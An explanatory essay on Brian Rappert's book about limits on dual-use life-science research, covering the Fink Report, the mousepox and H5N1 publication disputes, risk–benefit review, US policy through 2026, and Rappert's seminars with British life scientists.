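# Brian Rappert's "Biotechnology, Security and the Search for Limits": can limits be set on dangerous life-science research?

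## What is the book about, and what dispute did it enter?

In *Biotechnology, Security and the Search for Limits* (2007), Brian Rappert asks whether anyone can set limits on life-science research that might help people make biological weapons. Rappert is a sociologist at the University of Exeter who studies how people regulate technologies when they are uncertain and disagree. He treats the question of how a social scientist should study such limits just as seriously as whether they can be set.

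The book drew on a research project, "Coding Research: Biological Weapons, Security & the Silencing of Science", that Rappert ran with Malcolm Dando of the University of Bradford. The New Security Challenges Programme of the UK's Economic and Social Research Council funded the project. Its website collected material on codes of conduct for bioscientists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Biological Weapons & Codes of Conduct* page. Rappert and Dando also held seminars with practicing life scientists.

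Rappert divided the book into three parts. The first, "Scientific Research and Social Inquiry", opens with a chapter on the policy debate, followed by "Discussing Science" and "Inquiry, Engagement, and Education". The second, "The Conversations", has four chapters, three of them named for pairs of ideas in tension ("Openness and Constraint", "Neutrality and Bias", and "Expertise and Equality"). The third, "The Limits of Method", consists of the closing remarks.

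### Dual use

The dispute centred on dual use, the idea that the same research, technique or knowledge can serve both beneficial and destructive ends. For example, scientists make some vaccines by weakening a live virus, and many of the methods they use could also serve a weapons programme. This example comes from the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (October 2003), usually known as the Fink Report after the biologist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee that wrote it.

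The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned the development and possession of biological weapons since 1975, does little to separate good uses of basic research from bad ones. It distinguishes research by its purpose, allowing states to do research for peaceful or protective ends. But in basic research, permitted and prohibited work can look the same, as the National Academies committee conceded. This is why the problem is called a "dilemma", a word that the UK Parliament's *The Dual-Use Dilemma* (2009) reserves for cases where it is unclear how to prevent misuse "without foregoing beneficial applications".

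### From germs to findings

All of this was already known in 2001. In *The Dilemmas of Dual-use Research*, the book's first chapter, Rappert (2007) cites a 1997 US Department of Defense report that listed advances in genetic engineering and immunology among the trends affecting the likelihood of biological attack. Yet the report recommended only the usual measures against weapons proliferation. In Rappert's reading, analysts were reluctant to consider controlling research findings right up to September 2001.

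After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress first focused on controlling dangerous germs and the people who handle them. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 required laboratories to register and secure "select agents" (pathogens and toxins the government lists as dangerous), and staff who worked with them had to pass security checks. In *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Ronald Atlas, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, wrote that he thought these laws were sensible, though a few researchers had destroyed their cultures rather than submit to FBI screening. He also pointed out that such laws could do little on their own, because every threatening pathogen except smallpox occurs in nature.

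Knowledge was the harder problem, and by autumn 2001 people had begun to argue about it in print. In November *Nature* ran an interview with George Poste, a former head of research at the drug company SmithKline Beecham who was then chairing a Defense Department task force on bioterrorism. Poste said biology must "lose its innocence". He wanted more findings classified, questions about misuse on grant forms, security vetting of articles, and restricted access to some genetic sequences. In the *Financial Times* he distinguished "forbidden knowledge", which would put whole areas of research off limits, from "constrained knowledge", which scientists would be free to pursue but not always to publish. Rappert points out that Poste still left most of the policing to scientists themselves. He argued in part that if they did not act, legislators would impose harsher controls.

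At about the same time, Gerald Epstein, a security analyst at the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, named the problem "contentious research". He defined it as basic biological or biomedical work whose results could have immediate weapons implications, so that people may fairly ask whether and how scientists should do it and publish it. Without the word "immediate", the category would include most of microbiology. Epstein urged biologists to open talks with the security community, and offered as a model the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists had discussed the hazards of the new gene-splicing techniques. Asilomar is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the worry in 2001 was about knowledge. Atlas's article in Issues in Science and Technology makes clear that the rules that followed Asilomar kept risky organisms inside the laboratory but let knowledge circulate freely.

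Early in 2002 the Defense Department alarmed scientists by proposing that researchers it funded should need permission before disclosing their results. It later withdrew the proposal. Abigail Salyers, then president of the American Society for Microbiology, argued in *Science* that censorship would give "a false sense of protection". She said that if journals cut the methods from papers, other laboratories could not repeat the work and catch its errors, and that the best defence against bioterrorism was a research community that could collaborate openly and move fast. She admitted that the public might not trust scientists with that much freedom. Open exchange also had a defender within the government, the White House science adviser John Marburger. But the Homeland Security Act of 2002 added to scientists' unease by requiring federal agencies to safeguard "sensitive but unclassified" information.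 Congress did not define the category, and scientists feared that officials would stretch it to cover their work.

### Three experiments

The same three experiments came up again and again in these arguments.

Early in 2001, Australian researchers seeking an infectious contraceptive for pest mice reported that their altered mousepox virus killed even vaccinated animals. Mousepox is a relative of smallpox, and people feared that someone could defeat the smallpox vaccine in the same way. The National Academies committee thought the paper revealed little new, because earlier publications had already described similar effects. After the alarm, the editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Virology* reviewed the decision to publish and stood by it.

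In 2002 Eckard Wimmer and colleagues announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA, which raised the prospect of building other viruses without a sample. Representative Dave Weldon introduced a resolution in Congress criticising the publication, but it did not pass. Steven Block of Stanford University called the work "little more than a stunt", since biologists had long known it was possible. The editor of *Science*, which had published the paper, agreed with Block that the security fears did not deserve serious attention, but insisted that the experiment had proved a principle.

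Also in 2002, Ariella Rosengard and colleagues compared a smallpox protein with its counterpart in the virus used for vaccination. Some readers thought the result hinted at how to make the vaccine virus more lethal. A commentator on the paper replied that a vaccine virus altered in this way was very unlikely to be nearly as lethal as smallpox.

The National Academies committee found publication defensible in the first and third cases, and found no technical advantage for a terrorist in the second. Yet these were its leading examples of why research needed closer oversight. If even papers this notorious were fit to publish, reviewers would need some idea of what kind of paper should not be published.

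### The editors' statement and the Fink Report

Journal editors tried to deal with that difficulty before the committee reported. On January 9, 2003, the National Academy of Sciences held a public workshop on publication and security, and a smaller group met separately the next day. The result was a statement by the Journal Editors and Authors Group (2003), *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security*. Its 32 signatories included government officials as well as Fink, Poste, Wimmer and Rosengard, although Rappert describes the signatories as journal editors.

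Nearly everyone at the meeting agreed that some information was too dangerous to publish, although "we cannot now capture it with lists or definitions". They committed to handling security issues responsibly, and accepted that an editor might sometimes conclude that publishing a paper would do more harm than good, in which case the authors should modify it or the journal should not publish it. They also insisted that papers contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work, which is the same detail that a cautious editor would want to remove.

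The Fink committee, which had met between April 2002 and January 2003, published its report that October. The National Academies committee made seven recommendations:

1. Professional societies should teach scientists about dual use and their duty to reduce its risks.
2. The Department of Health and Human Services should extend the existing review of genetic-engineering work to seven classes of "experiments of concern".
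3. Scientists and journals should themselves review manuscripts for security risks.
4. The department should set up a national board to advise on the whole system.
5. The government should rely on existing law to secure pathogens and supervise staff, and the board should review those rules periodically.
6. Security and law-enforcement agencies should keep up regular contact with life scientists.
7. Policymakers and scientists from different countries should create an international forum to harmonise their rules.

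The seven classes cover experiments that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective; make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs; make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent; make a pathogen spread more easily; change the range of species it infects; help it escape diagnosis or detection; or make a biological agent or toxin usable as a weapon. The committee wanted informed people to discuss such work first, but did not want to ban it.

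This pre-project review, a security check on an experiment before it begins, would start with the researcher declaring on a form whether the proposal fell into one of the classes. The institution's biosafety committee, a local body that already checked genetic-engineering work, would then weigh the likely benefits against the dangers. It could let the project go ahead or refer a hard case to a national committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and possibly to the NIH director. Pre-publication review, the check on a finished manuscript, would stay voluntary, and journals would run it.

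The National Academies committee had reasons for relying so heavily on self-governance in a security policy. Regulation works best where officials can say clearly what they are regulating, and nobody could draw a clear boundary around dangerous biology. The committee considered the controls on nuclear science and cryptography but decided they would not work in a field that was so large, published so much and was unused to thinking about security. Biomedical journals had published more than 490,000 articles in 2001 alone. The committee also declined to endorse a "sensitive but unclassified" category for the life sciences, because it judged that vague labels would frighten researchers away from biodefence and that this was a greater risk than the accidental publication of something dangerous.

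Rappert finds a tension in the committee's report between its wish to curb research and its wish not to impede it. The tension is clearest in the discussion of methods sections. The committee wrote that withholding methods would violate the norm that other scientists can challenge any result, but that printing them might give important information to terrorists or foreign weapons programmes. It did not resolve this conflict. It also described the spread of biological knowledge as inevitable, which raises doubts about how much any control on publication could achieve.

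Rappert also notes that the committee did not try to estimate how large the threat from dual-use research was, or how it compared with other kinds of terrorism or with natural disease. This omission matters because people's views about what to do depended on that estimate. Some analysts pointed out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and still struggled to use naturally occurring pathogens, and concluded that terrorists were unlikely to exploit advanced biology. Others worried about state-backed attacks, or about what individuals might be able to do in a few decades. According to the UK Parliament briefing, many British scientists and non-proliferation experts thought Americans had overstated the bioterrorism risk from advanced DNA synthesis. Rappert chose, as a matter of method, not to try to settle the question in this chapter.

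### A board and a budget

The government took up the fourth recommendation quickly. On March 4, 2004, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). HHS (2004) said the board would have up to 25 voting members, from fields ranging from microbiology to intelligence, law enforcement and scientific publishing, and would advise every federal agency that conducted or supported life-science research. According to Shea's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (2007), the board's charter gave it twelve duties, including advising on criteria for identifying dual-use research and guidelines for weighing its risks against its benefits. The board did not meet until June 30, 2005. US policy has changed repeatedly since then, most recently with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*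 (2026), which the White House science office approved in July 2026.

Meanwhile the government was paying for far more of this research. By Rappert's figures, US civilian biodefence funding rose about eighteenfold, from $417 million in 2001 to $7,650 million in 2004. The biodefence budget at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases went from $53 million to $1,629 million. Supporters argued that science was the best protection against an attack. Critics replied that the money distorted research priorities and raised the chance of an accidental or deliberate release. The National Academies committee described biodefence as the sort of work "likely to pose the most severe dual use dilemmas". In late 2003, for example, a team at St Louis University working on a federal biodefence grant reported a version of the mousepox virus that killed every vaccinated mouse.

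## Can reviewing experiments and papers one by one set limits?

Journals, funders and advisory bodies mostly settled on handling work like the St Louis experiment through risk–benefit review, in which someone weighs the harm a single proposal or manuscript might do against the good, then decides whether it should go ahead. The World Health Organization (WHO), the American Medical Association and several British funders took up versions of this review. In 2004 Rappert gave papers at two workshops, one held by Italy's national science academy and the other sponsored by NATO, in which he doubted that such review would restrict much. He repeats the argument in the book's first chapter.

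### Why Rappert expected review to stop very little

A reviewer can usually say what research adds to knowledge and what uses might follow. Harm is much harder to prove, because few people know how a hostile group would develop the research. Showing that a restriction would make anyone safer is just as hard. Rappert (2014) adds in *Why has not there been more research of concern?* that most people in the debate assume research brings benefits but expect anyone who alleges a risk to prove it.

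A reviewer who sees how someone could misuse a finding must then judge whether it helps attackers more than defenders. Rappert thought the answer would almost always favour defenders, who have far more expertise and money. Governments also hoped to stay ahead of biological threats through innovation, and nobody can develop a countermeasure to a danger that nobody has described. On this reasoning, a worrying result is a reason to publish. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that some experts took a similar view of the Australian mousepox paper. They thought it had helped security because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough against smallpox and prompted work on drugs.

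Rappert also objects to judging findings one at a time, because capabilities build up over many papers that each add only a little. He would ask what is being made routine and which directions of research deserve funding, rather than whether one finding is dangerous or one experiment should go ahead. His best example is the 1918 influenza virus. When scientists published the last of its genetic sequence and a reconstruction of the virus in 2005, Rappert points out, they were finishing a long line of funded and published work. Anyone with doubts could have raised them years before the manuscripts reached *Science* and *Nature*. Reviewers are also more likely to see the newest and most expensive techniques, which they can reasonably doubt a terrorist could copy, than techniques that have become cheap.

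A 2013 WHO report said that the only way to eliminate the potential for misuse was to do no research, which was neither feasible nor advisable. Rappert replies that funders never have enough money for everything and already turn down whole lines of work. This is a good reply, although a funder choosing between lines of research knows no more about future attackers than an editor does. The funder's advantage is choosing before there is a result to suppress.

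Rappert also thought the debate lacked ambition. After Hiroshima, physicists such as Niels Bohr argued that only a new kind of international politics, with much more openness about security, could deal with nuclear weapons. Rappert heard little like this from life scientists. In 2004 he thought it was fair to describe the measures taken so far as partly a way to show the public that someone was dealing with the problem. People who considered the threat exaggerated might be content with that, even though the measures took a lot of work.

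### Probability times consequence

In the classic model, the risk of an event is its probability multiplied by its consequence. If an accident has a one in a thousand chance of happening and would kill 10,000 people, the expected loss is ten deaths, and one can compare that number with an expected benefit.

A reviewer assessing a manuscript has to estimate the chance that somebody will use this particular finding to cause harm. As Rappert describes the task, the reviewer does not know who the user is, what they want to make or when they might make it. There have been too few biological attacks to supply a base rate, and states and groups hide their weapons programmes. The consequences of an attack are a little easier to estimate, because a virologist can say something about how lethal or contagious an altered virus might be, but they also depend on which weapon someone builds and what vaccines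 and drugs exist by then. Strictly speaking, the reviewer also needs to estimate how much publishing the paper would change the probability of an attack.

If one reviewer puts the probability at one in a thousand and another at one in a million, and neither has evidence, their risk estimates differ by a factor of a thousand before they discuss the virus. Rappert calls this condition "ignorance", meaning that reviewers lack both the information and a method for using it.

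A lack of evidence about risk does not have to lead to publication. After September 2001, the US government took sweeping domestic and military measures on thin evidence because it feared unlikely but catastrophic attacks. In the life sciences, a similar lack of evidence led to almost no restrictions. Rappert attributes the difference to starting assumptions, above all that science is normally open and that anyone who wants to depart from openness must justify doing so.

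Official guidance did not fill the gap. In 2007 the NSABB, the US advisory board, proposed the narrower category of dual-use research of concern (DURC), for work that people could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. It wanted researchers to identify such work and their institutions to assess how likely misuse was and how bad it would be. It described who should do this and in what order, but not how to arrive at the estimates. *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern*, published in *Research Ethics* in January 2026, describes scholarly agreement that everyone with a stake in DURC has ethical responsibilities for it, starting with the researchers, but this agreement does not provide the missing estimates.

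### What reviewers flagged

Rappert's argument makes a prediction, which is that reviewers will flag little and stop almost nothing. By the time he wrote the first chapter, journals with security reviews had refused no papers on these grounds and had modified two out of tens of thousands. Rappert (2008), in *The benefits, risks, and threats of biotechnology*, called it a curiosity that people so often said any knowledge could serve destructive ends, yet hardly ever identified any as "of concern". His 2014 article gives fuller figures, which work out as follows:

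| Reviewer | What it reviewed | What it flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 sent for extra security review | 0.02% (1 in 5,300) |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 flagged, none rejected for this reason | 0.04% (1 in 2,600) |
| NIH, external projects, early 2012 | 381 projects on high-consequence pathogens and toxins | 10 designated DURC | 2.6% (1 in 38) |
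| NIH, its own laboratories, early 2012 | 404 such projects | none | 0% |

The rate for NIH's external projects is 70 to 140 times higher than the journals' rates, probably mainly because NIH counted only work on dangerous agents. Labeling work as DURC also did not mean stopping it. The Wellcome Trust, a large British funder, flagged two applications between 2009 and early 2014 and rejected both because the science was weak, not because they had been flagged.

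These figures fit the prediction, but they also fit other explanations. Very little research may be dangerous. Reviewers may miss what is dangerous, especially since the first judgement often falls to researchers who know little about dual use. Scientists may also drop or alter worrying work before any reviewer sees it, and some evidence supports this last explanation. In a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nearly one in six respondents said they had changed something about their research because of worries about bioterrorism. However, only 16% of those approached completed the survey, and people who worry about bioterrorism were probably more likely to answer.

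Someone with security expertise would have to review a sample of the unflagged papers to tell these explanations apart. The 28 flagged papers at Nature Publishing Group come closest to testing Rappert's own explanation, because reviewers noticed something in them and still rejected none. But 28 papers is a small sample, and the publisher may have been right not to reject any of them.

### The H5N1 papers

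In one famous case reviewers did oppose publication, at least for a few months. H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but is often fatal when it does. Lewis and colleagues cite WHO figures of 454 deaths among 860 confirmed cases. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had adapted the virus to spread between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, working at the University of Wisconsin, had reached a similar result by a different method. Both altered viruses could spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

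The NSABB reviewed the papers that November and advised the journals to publish them without certain details. Edwards, Revill and Bezuidenhout (2014), in *From Cases to Capacity*, describe the resistance this advice met. The editor of *Science* would remove details only if the US government had a transparent plan for giving them to responsible scientists who asked. WHO worried that the affair would damage international agreements on sharing flu samples. Leading researchers disputed the board's technical reasoning, and flu scientists paused their own work, at first for 60 days but eventually for about a year. In February 2012 a WHO meeting favoured publishing both papers in full, once the question of how to explain them to the public had been addressed.

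The NSABB met again in late March 2012 and reversed itself, citing new information that made immediate misuse look less likely and the health benefits look greater. The vote on one of the papers was 12 to 6. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained in a leaked letter that the meeting had been biased towards finding a way out of a difficult situation, and that this approach would "kick the can down the road". Rappert at one point dates the vote to March 2013, which must be a slip, because he puts the reversal in March 2012 and *Science* printed Fouchier's paper in June 2012. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* also places the board's reviews in 2011 and 2012.

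The case is evidence that reviewers can sometimes find a paper too risky to print in full. But it supports Rappert on the method, because the board cited its 2007 framework when it changed its mind, and that framework had never explained how to weigh risks against benefits. Timing also mattered, because the US government had paid for both projects, but the board saw them only after the results existed and one author had discussed his at a conference.

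### The case for judging anyway

Even if all of this is true, reviewers could still apply a stricter standard and reject more experiments and papers, which is an obvious remedy if they have been too lenient. Miller and Selgelid (2008), in *Ethical and philosophical consideration of the dual-use dilemma in the biological sciences*, argue that scientists should sometimes avoid a project when the potential for harmful misuse is great, and that governments must face hard choices about more oversight, regulation and perhaps even censorship. They offer this as an alternative to the Fink Report's heavy reliance on self-governance.

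Lewis and colleagues make the best practical case for reviewing work one piece at a time, because they show how a reviewer might reason without a numerical probability of misuse. They agree with Rappert that no clear line separates safe biology from dangerous biology. They advise reviewers to ask how much a finding adds to what is already available, and to think of a weapon as a puzzle with several missing pieces. A finding that supplies the hardest piece is the most hazardous. The hazard also depends on who is likely to attack. If the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated states, they probably know the easy findings already, so publishing those mostly helps everyone else. If there are many unskilled attackers, even an easy finding might give them a step they could not have managed alone.

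Lewis and colleagues then ask which form of disclosure gives defenders the largest advantage. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no antitoxin worked against it. This limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment, though it looked responsible. Other laboratories eventually tested the strain and found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin. In this case Lewis and colleagues lean towards at least limited disclosure. They set a higher bar for disclosing the mousepox result, because the worst case is a vaccine-resistant smallpox. For H5N1 they see a dilemma, since publishing helps people who might misuse the virus and withholding makes it harder to watch for dangerous mutations in wild birds.

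This is clearly better than telling reviewers to weigh risks against benefits. Reviewers can often compare two findings, or two ways of releasing the same finding, even when they cannot put a figure on either. But they still have to guess who the attackers are. Lewis and colleagues also say that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. That is a choice about who bears the burden of proof, and it brings them close to the position Rappert went on to explore.

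### Precaution

Precaution, in the broad sense common in environmental policy, means that people can deliberate or act before they have definitive evidence of harm. Rappert quotes a critic who thinks this approach is quite wrong for dual-use technology. The critic argues that precautionary rules would stigmatise legitimate work and would be unworkable because so many things could be misused.

Rappert answers that this describes only one kind of precaution. Some versions only supplement ordinary risk assessment when there is a credible threat of serious harm but no certainty. Others allow for uncertainty that may never go away, and may set a rule for a whole class of research instead of judging each case. The most sweeping versions promote or prohibit entire technologies, and the critic's objection applies mainly to those.

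Rappert is more interested in precaution as a way of deliberating. The people involved would state their starting assumptions openly, including who has to prove what. They would use methods such as scenario analysis and horizon scanning, which explore what nobody knows instead of reducing it to one figure. They would also bring in more kinds of experts, as well as members of the public, whom the NSABB had tended to treat as a source of misunderstanding.

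The H5N1 dispute shows why Rappert might prefer deliberation to a fixed rule. Osterholm and another board member, David Relman, invoked the precautionary principle to argue for withholding parts of Fouchier's work, but someone who feared a natural pandemic more could have invoked it to argue for publication. Discussing these assumptions would at least have clarified what the two sides disagreed about. It would not have settled what the editor of *Science* should print, and Rappert concedes that precautionary approaches have rarely supplied definite rules for decisions. So deliberation could improve risk–benefit review, or move it to an earlier stage, but someone would still have to decide whether to approve an experiment or paper.

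### US rules since 2012

For more than a decade, US policy worked by reviewing projects. A March 2012 policy required federal agencies to look for dual use research of concern (DURC) in the research they funded, and a 2014 policy gave similar duties to universities and other institutions. Both applied only to certain kinds of experiment on a short list of agents. Guidance in 2017 added a review for work on potential pandemic pathogens. A May 2024 policy covered both DURC and "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential", and required oversight of proposals likely to create, transfer or use such pathogens.

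An executive order of May 5, 2025 directed agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research, broadly work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more contagious, until the White House produced a new policy. *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* points out that the seven outcomes covered by the order came from the older DURC policies, but that institutions also had to judge whether the results "could cause significant societal consequences", which no earlier policy had required. The White House then missed its own deadline for the new policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay.

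The new policy came in July 2026 and replaced all the earlier ones. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of NIH called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The text published by ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. Most of the seven resemble the Fink Report's experiments of concern. The two new ones are making a host population more susceptible and re-creating an extinct or eradicated agent. The Fink committee had asked only for review of such experiments, whereas the government now refuses to fund them. The ban would probably cover the H5N1 work.

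The policy bars a category of research, but officials still have to decide project by project what belongs in it. Researchers must declare in writing whether a proposal meets the definition. If it might, they and a committee at their institution analyze its risks and benefits, and a single federal review body then recommends whether the government should fund the work. Under a footnote to the definition, reviewers should weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm. Applying the ban therefore still requires weighing benefits against risks, including the probability that nobody could estimate.

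Two changes bear on Rappert's criticisms. The decision now comes mainly at the funding stage, where he wanted more attention. The federal body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers said their work raised no concern, which could provide the count of missed cases that the earlier figures lack. Journals still decide what to publish, and their editors "could consider" a stricter review. The ban does not cover research without federal funding, or purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity on the government's list of concern.

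The policy gave agencies until mid-October 2026 to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance. It gave institutions until mid-January 2027 to form their committees. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, all potential dangerous gain-of-function research stays paused until NIH has set its own requirements.

Scientists on both sides of the older argument are uneasy about the wording. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control, thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, one of Lewis's co-authors, said more bluntly that it was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects paused since 2025 concern tuberculosis, a treatable disease that spreads slowly.

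## How did Rappert study a problem whose facts were disputed?

People who disagree about how strict the rules should be often disagree first about how dangerous the research is. A sociologist studying their dispute can try to find out who is right about the danger, or study how each side reached its view and persuaded others. Rappert discusses this choice near the end of Chapter 1.

### Facts or claims

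Objectivists try to establish how serious a problem really is and what causes it. An objectivist studying dual-use research would ask how likely a terrorist is to copy the mousepox experiment, and whether withholding the paper would have made that less likely. Constructivists study how people come to define something as a problem and make their claims about it credible. A constructivist would ask why the same three experiments turned up in so many arguments, and who got to speak as an expert on them. The answers to those questions don't depend on whether the mousepox paper ever helped anyone build a weapon.

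Rappert takes a constructivist approach in most of Chapter 1. He compares what Poste, Salyers, the Fink committee and others said, and mostly avoids judging how great the danger is. He reasons that public concern about a problem can rise or fall without any change in the problem itself, as sociologists have argued about homelessness and road rage. The exception is his critique of risk–benefit review, which he offers as a sample of a different kind of analysis. He points out that anyone who argues this way has to take a position on disputed facts. To claim that findings would nearly always favour defenders, for example, he had to assume that he knew something about the attackers.

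Rappert thinks that in practice nobody can remain purely an objectivist or purely a constructivist. An objectivist who runs into disagreement about drug use or unemployment soon starts asking why people find certain figures credible, which is a constructivist question. A constructivist has to choose which statements to report and decide what to do about points that nobody in the dispute raised. Rappert admits that he could have covered quite different issues in his account of dual use.

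In 1985, Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch made a sharper objection, to what they called "ontological gerrymandering". *The Constructionist as Claims-Maker* (Puddephatt, 2021) describes this as treating some people's claims as socially constructed while making realist claims about social conditions. For example, a sociologist might write that alarm about biological weapons soared after 2001 although the weapons had become no easier to make. The alarm seems to need a social explanation only because the danger supposedly stayed the same. But that claim rests on somebody's assessment of the danger, which is as open to dispute as any other. The sociologist has exempted a convenient claim from scrutiny, much as a politician draws electoral boundaries for advantage.

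Rappert accepts the objection and applies it to the chapter he has just written. He had opened with a quotation saying that social problems can come and go "independent of any change in actual conditions", which makes sense only if somebody can say what the actual conditions were. He had also compared people's accounts of dual-use potential while assuming that some such potential existed, and he had examined their claims much more closely than the evidence he used to question them.

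Some constructivists try to avoid assumptions about actual conditions by studying only the rhetoric that makes claims persuasive. Rappert replies that this exempts the analyst, whose own writing is also rhetoric. Others accept that they must take some things for granted, because otherwise they could not explain why one definition of a problem comes to dominate policy. Rappert quotes the sociologist Àlvarez, who held that social scientists have a right and perhaps an obligation to help identify problems and propose remedies. Àlvarez added that this is a moral enterprise, since it lends weight to some groups' claims and detracts from others'.

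Rappert concludes only that, because every analysis takes a good deal for granted, analysts should choose their questions carefully and be able to justify their assumptions. This is sensible, but it doesn't explain how analysts would notice an assumption they share with everyone they read. One way is to present the assumption to other people and see how they respond.

### Testing assumptions aloud

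Chris Argyris, who studied how organisations learn, and the philosopher Donald Schön thought that people act on theories they rarely notice, which may differ from the ones they profess. *Action science and organizational learning* (Argyris, 1995) describes how people acting on these theories unintentionally create "defensive routines" that stop their organisation from learning. For instance, a manager who believes that staff cannot take criticism may soften every bad report and so never find out whether the belief is true. In what Argyris called action science, a researcher helps people notice such theories, test them and then change how they act.

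Seven of the sixteen references listed in the book's third chapter, *Inquiry, Engagement, and Education* (Rappert, 2007), are to works by Argyris, alone or with colleagues such as Schön. The chapter also cites two American pragmatist philosophers, John Dewey and Richard Rorty. The influence of Argyris is easiest to see in the seminars with life scientists. Dando and Rappert feared that scientists would feel threatened by the questions and answer defensively, and they cite Argyris when explaining this fear in *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences* (2005), a briefing paper on the early seminars. They set out to challenge participants on the "data, assumptions, and inferences" behind their answers. They also tested their own assumptions about what scientists would find worth discussing by revising their questions as they went along.

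### The seminars

Dando and Rappert had found in interviews in 2002 and 2003 that British life scientists knew little about dual use. They decided against a questionnaire because people might misunderstand the questions, interpret them differently or dismiss them. One-to-one interviews would have allowed some discussion, but Dando and Rappert also wanted scientists to question one another.

Between October 2004 and May 2005 the researchers ran 25 university seminars, the first two as pilots. Eighteen were in England, three in Scotland, two in Wales, one in Northern Ireland and one in Germany. Most took a slot in a department's regular weekly series. Departments expected their staff to attend, so the audience included people who would have skipped a talk on biological weapons as irrelevant to their work, according to *In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC*, a paper by Rappert, Chevrier and Dando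 for the 2006 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention. Some self-selection remained, because the researchers had approached 85 departments at 75 universities and most did not host a seminar, though several had no series to offer. Attendance averaged 25, compared with five to nine people in an ordinary focus group, and in some sessions many people never spoke.

The speakers at these seminars questioned the audience, the reverse of a normal departmental seminar. In the later seminars they described the mousepox experiment, then asked whether the *Journal of Virology* and the popular magazine *New Scientist* should each have published it. Next they described similar results that other researchers had published earlier without any fuss, and asked what options there were for publishing such work. They then asked whether the Australians should have done the experiment at all if they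 had recognised the danger beforehand. The remaining slides covered follow-up work on rabbitpox and cowpox, a national oversight committee like the one in the Fink Report, and codes of conduct. The moderators tried to let everyone who wanted to speak do so before moving on, and rarely got past eight or ten slides in the hour.

The two researchers taped the sessions with the audience's agreement, promised not to identify any person or institution, and analysed the transcripts separately. The briefing paper draws on the two pilots and 15 later seminars but doesn't report how often the two analysts agreed. That would have been useful, because they had to infer the answers to six questions they never asked directly, such as whether biological weapons were a major threat and whether local pre-project review could work. They based these inferences on what people said about mousepox and the other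 cases.

### How the questions changed

Dando and Rappert planned the early slides to find the point at which scientists would start to worry. They included the synthesis of poliovirus because they expected few people to object to it, and followed it with a slide on how fast synthesis techniques were improving. The attempt to recreate the 1918 influenza virus was the extreme case. But participants kept saying that science was inevitable, and that if one laboratory did not do an experiment, another would. Anyone who believes this has little reason to treat the 1918 virus differently from polio.

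The moderators therefore dropped the slides on speed and on 1918 influenza, and added one about the rapid growth of US biodefence programmes. They hoped that when someone in the audience called the science inevitable, a colleague would reply that it depends partly on what governments choose to fund. No one did, so the moderators next made the point themselves, with a slide that compared the limited money for many tropical diseases with the sums recently provided for likely weapons agents. This tended to end any discussion that was under way.

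The moderators had more success when they probed first and challenged later. When a participant said that science was inevitable, they asked why, and challenged the claim only once the conversation reached a relevant topic, such as how researchers get their funding. They handled another common claim, that findings would spread whatever anyone did, in much the same way. Some participants said instead that publication was fairly harmless because papers contained too little detail for anyone to repeat the work easily, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. If both claims came up in one seminar, the moderators got the participants to discuss them, and if only one came up, the moderators raised the other.

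The moderators were saying much the same things about funding, but people who had fallen silent in front of a slide would now argue about it. Argyris's account of defensive reactions would explain this. But the only evidence is the moderators' own sense of which sessions went well, and they had also had more practice by then.

Rappert and colleagues describe a similar change to the questions about publication. Nearly every audience favoured publishing the mousepox result in a scientific journal, usually arguing that "we need to know". The moderators used the slide about *New Scientist* to ask who "we" were, and the scientists disagreed sharply about that.

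### Could the moderators be neutral?

Dando and Rappert say that they tried to stay neutral on the questions while challenging everybody's reasons. These aims are compatible, since a moderator can ask both supporters and opponents of censorship how they know what they claim. In these seminars, though, nearly all the prepared challenges were for opponents. Rappert and colleagues discovered this when a professor who had hosted a session for staff asked for another, attended largely by first-year biology students. The students leaned towards limiting publication, giving up some lines of research and imposing oversight. Many of the moderators' questions were of little use with them, having been developed for people who doubted that such controls could work. Rappert and colleagues concluded that they had designed the seminar "around challenging a limited profile of responses".

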